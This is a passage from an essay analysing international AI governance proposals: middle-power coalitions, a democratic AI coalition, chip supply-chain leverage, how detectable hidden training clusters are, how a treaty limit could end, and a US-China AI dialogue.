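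One critic objected that the United States could pressure members individually and make leaving early attractive to each of them. A member of the team behind the plan agreed that this was a good point the first version had not dealt with, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. But he thought the coalition ultimately depended on conviction, because it would be hard to tempt a government that expected even the best outcome of superintelligence to be American rule over its country.

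Penalties for leaving would help only if the remaining members imposed them, and Washington would be pressing those members not to. The penalties would also make governments more reluctant to sign. Members' conviction that the treaty is necessary would probably do more to keep them in, but it would have to survive a change of government in every important member. Several governments abandoned the shipping framework after American threats, and members of the middle-power treaty would have to risk far more.

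The same critic argued that if American or Chinese leaders believed superintelligence was two to five years away, they might accept enormous economic losses to get it first. The reply was that the harshest economic measures could at least slow the superpowers down, giving middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. Most middle powers have no such deterrent against the United States, and many depend on American forces for defence.

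Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan honest about what it would take to change American or Chinese AI development from outside, but hopeless because it offers governments no way to back down and large rewards for deserting. He also thinks such plans do harm, because American politicians who see safety advocates using foreign governments to restrain American companies become more hostile to any treaty, including one they might otherwise have accepted. He would rather middle powers work on defences against the misuse of AI and on protecting their economies.

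Leicht is probably right about the plan as a whole, but two parts of it could be useful on their own, and neither requires threatening a superpower with war. Other treaties could borrow the entry threshold, and agreeing on penalties in advance would make it harder for a holdout to negotiate separate exemptions.

### A coalition of democracies

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition to stay ahead in AI. They would secure their own supply chain, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries, and use AI to gain military superiority. They would also offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported them. As more countries accepted the offer, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and might eventually stop competing in return for the same benefits.

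This coalition would deliberately exclude China and limit other countries' AI development without limiting its own. Scher and colleagues class the essay's proposal as a plan to race ahead while slowing opponents. They reject such plans because nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, so one built by a democracy would be just as dangerous. The coalition could also provoke the pre-emptive attack that Katzke and Futerman fear.

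By Amodei's reasoning, the slowdown he now favours could last only as long as the democracies' lead over China. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement, and China has little reason to help a coalition whose stated aim is to defeat it.

### Who controls the chips?

All of these plans rely on withholding chips from outsiders. Frontier models need thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can handle each stage of making them. Scher and colleagues argue that this makes the supply chain fairly easy to monitor and very hard to copy in secret.

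| Stage | Who dominates it | Could other countries withhold it from the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (United States) | No |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | Yes, but ASML needs American parts |
| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90% of the market | Mostly, but TSMC also has a factory in Arizona |
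| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Partly |

In theory, a coalition without the United States could seriously damage American AI. The Netherlands could stop supplying chipmaking machines, and Taiwan and South Korea could stop supplying chips. But ASML's most advanced machines use a light source developed in California, and chip factories everywhere use American equipment and design software. American export rules can cover foreign goods made with American technology, and in 2020 the United States used such rules to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

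Taiwan and South Korea also rely on the United States for protection from threatening neighbours. Leicht calls using this leverage "economically suicidal", though he thinks some countries might still try it if AI ruined their economies. Only a desperate government would join such an embargo, and all the main suppliers would have to be desperate at the same time.

The United States and its allies already use the supply chain against China. American controls on advanced chips began in 2022, but China has stayed fairly close behind by renting chips abroad, distilling American models and building its own chip industry. MIRI's draft would close some of these routes, because it would also stop members from developing the more advanced models that outsiders copy, but it could not undo the chip factories China has already built.

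An embargo also doesn't affect the chips a country already has. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, and they would keep working for several years. If it refused to join, an embargo would slow the growth of its chip supply long before it stopped any training.

More efficient training weakens the embargo further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability fall threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a country whose stock of chips had stopped growing could train models that would previously have needed nine times as many chips.

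The same trend undermines the limit on training. MIRI's draft would forbid training a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today. If the computation needed keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the same model would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and a country could then train it without permission. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods and lets the agreement's staff lower the limits. But members cannot ban research in a country that refuses to join, and a method its researchers publish helps developers everywhere.

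A country that refuses to join could also hide a smaller project. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. On the same assumptions, 1,000 would need about 12 days.

| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Chance of finding it |
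|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About a day | Probably good |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Uncertain |
| 100 H100s | Four months | Poor |
| 16 H100s | Two years | Very poor |

MIRI's draft deliberately sets its limit slightly below the level of near-frontier models in 2025, so one secret run of this size would not necessarily be dangerous. It would be more dangerous if training methods had improved by then. The chip supply chain therefore gives an agreement a good deal of power at first, but less each year unless members can also slow research outside their borders.

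### When would a limit end?

A government is less likely to accept a limit on AI if it cannot see how the limit would end. Finke looked at arms-control and environmental treaties, including those on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer. None of them sets out specific conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. They mainly describe how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke imagines an agreement that NATO members and China have signed, while some states with much weaker AI industries remain outside. It caps the computing power used in training, and members raise the cap gradually as the danger falls. He judges each possible condition for raising it by four tests:

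- whether it tracks the real danger;
- whether it leaves governments enough freedom;
- whether everyone can tell when it has been met;
- whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

A fixed end date is the easiest condition to check, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe, and developers would spend the last months preparing to start again. An expert council could judge the danger directly, but governments might not accept its judgment, because the experts could weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently or be more cautious than the politicians. Members could also ask researchers to solve specific problems, such as proving mathematically that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs. That condition would be clearer, though nobody knows whether solving those problems would make AI safe in general.

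Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for what follows. Governments could then sign without first agreeing on what counts as safe. But they would be accepting conditions they had not seen, so each would want strong influence over the organisation. The argument over those conditions might move there from the treaty talks.

He would let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. That is fairly short, since about 70% of the 86 agreements in a study he cites required longer notice. He chose four months so that members could respond if an outsider obtained enough chips for a frontier training run and began building a data centre for them.

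MIRI's draft requires three times as much notice and takes away the leaving state's chips. The plans differ largely because they make different assumptions about outsiders. A long notice period is tolerable if members can keep chips from everyone else, because no outsider will then catch up quickly. Otherwise, an outsider might overtake a member that has to wait a year before it can respond, and a government that feared this might break the treaty instead of waiting.

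A country that keeps refusing to join could also affect when members relax the limit. They might raise it because that country was catching up, even though AI had become no safer. The agreement could then fail even if members followed its rules for ending it.

### What would a deal between Washington and Beijing leave for others?

The United States and China could also negotiate with each other first and deal with other countries later. After a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI. Axios reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. The two governments announced the talks under different names, with the Americans calling them the "Super Intelligence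 Dialogue" and the Chinese calling them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what anyone may build. A channel could still be useful if, say, an AI agent from one country broke into computer systems in the other, because the governments could ask each other what had happened before assuming an attack. It might also help officials learn what the other side fears, which they would need to know before negotiating anything stricter.

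Talks of this kind have led to limits before. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. In August, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It helped that they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958 and that each could detect the other's tests in those places without inspectors. They left out underground tests because those were harder to detect.

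More than 100 other countries soon signed the test-ban treaty, but France and China refused. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty lasted because neither country's tests threatened the American and Soviet lead in nuclear weapons. An AI pact could likewise last without some countries only if they were far behind and stayed there. The estimate that another country would catch up in a couple of years suggests that the pact would soon need more members, or at least other countries' help in controlling chips.

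An agreement would first need the supplier states, because the United States and China could hardly control the production of advanced chips without Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. China would not accept Taiwan as a fellow signatory, but Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept limits on AI chips much as it does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the inspecting agency.

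Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would run the agreement and could amend it without any other country's consent. Their inspectors would have to approve every larger training run in every member country, so a French company such as Mistral would have to show them its code and data. In return, France could buy chips and would be safer from a superintelligence that someone else built.

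Most governments would probably accept, if reluctantly, because they could not get advanced chips elsewhere and no superpower would back their refusal. This would be what Gruber calls go-it-alone power. The suppliers could ask for more. The Netherlands, for example, could demand a European seat on the Executive Council in return for cooperating on chipmaking machines. The draft allows the two founders to add such a seat.
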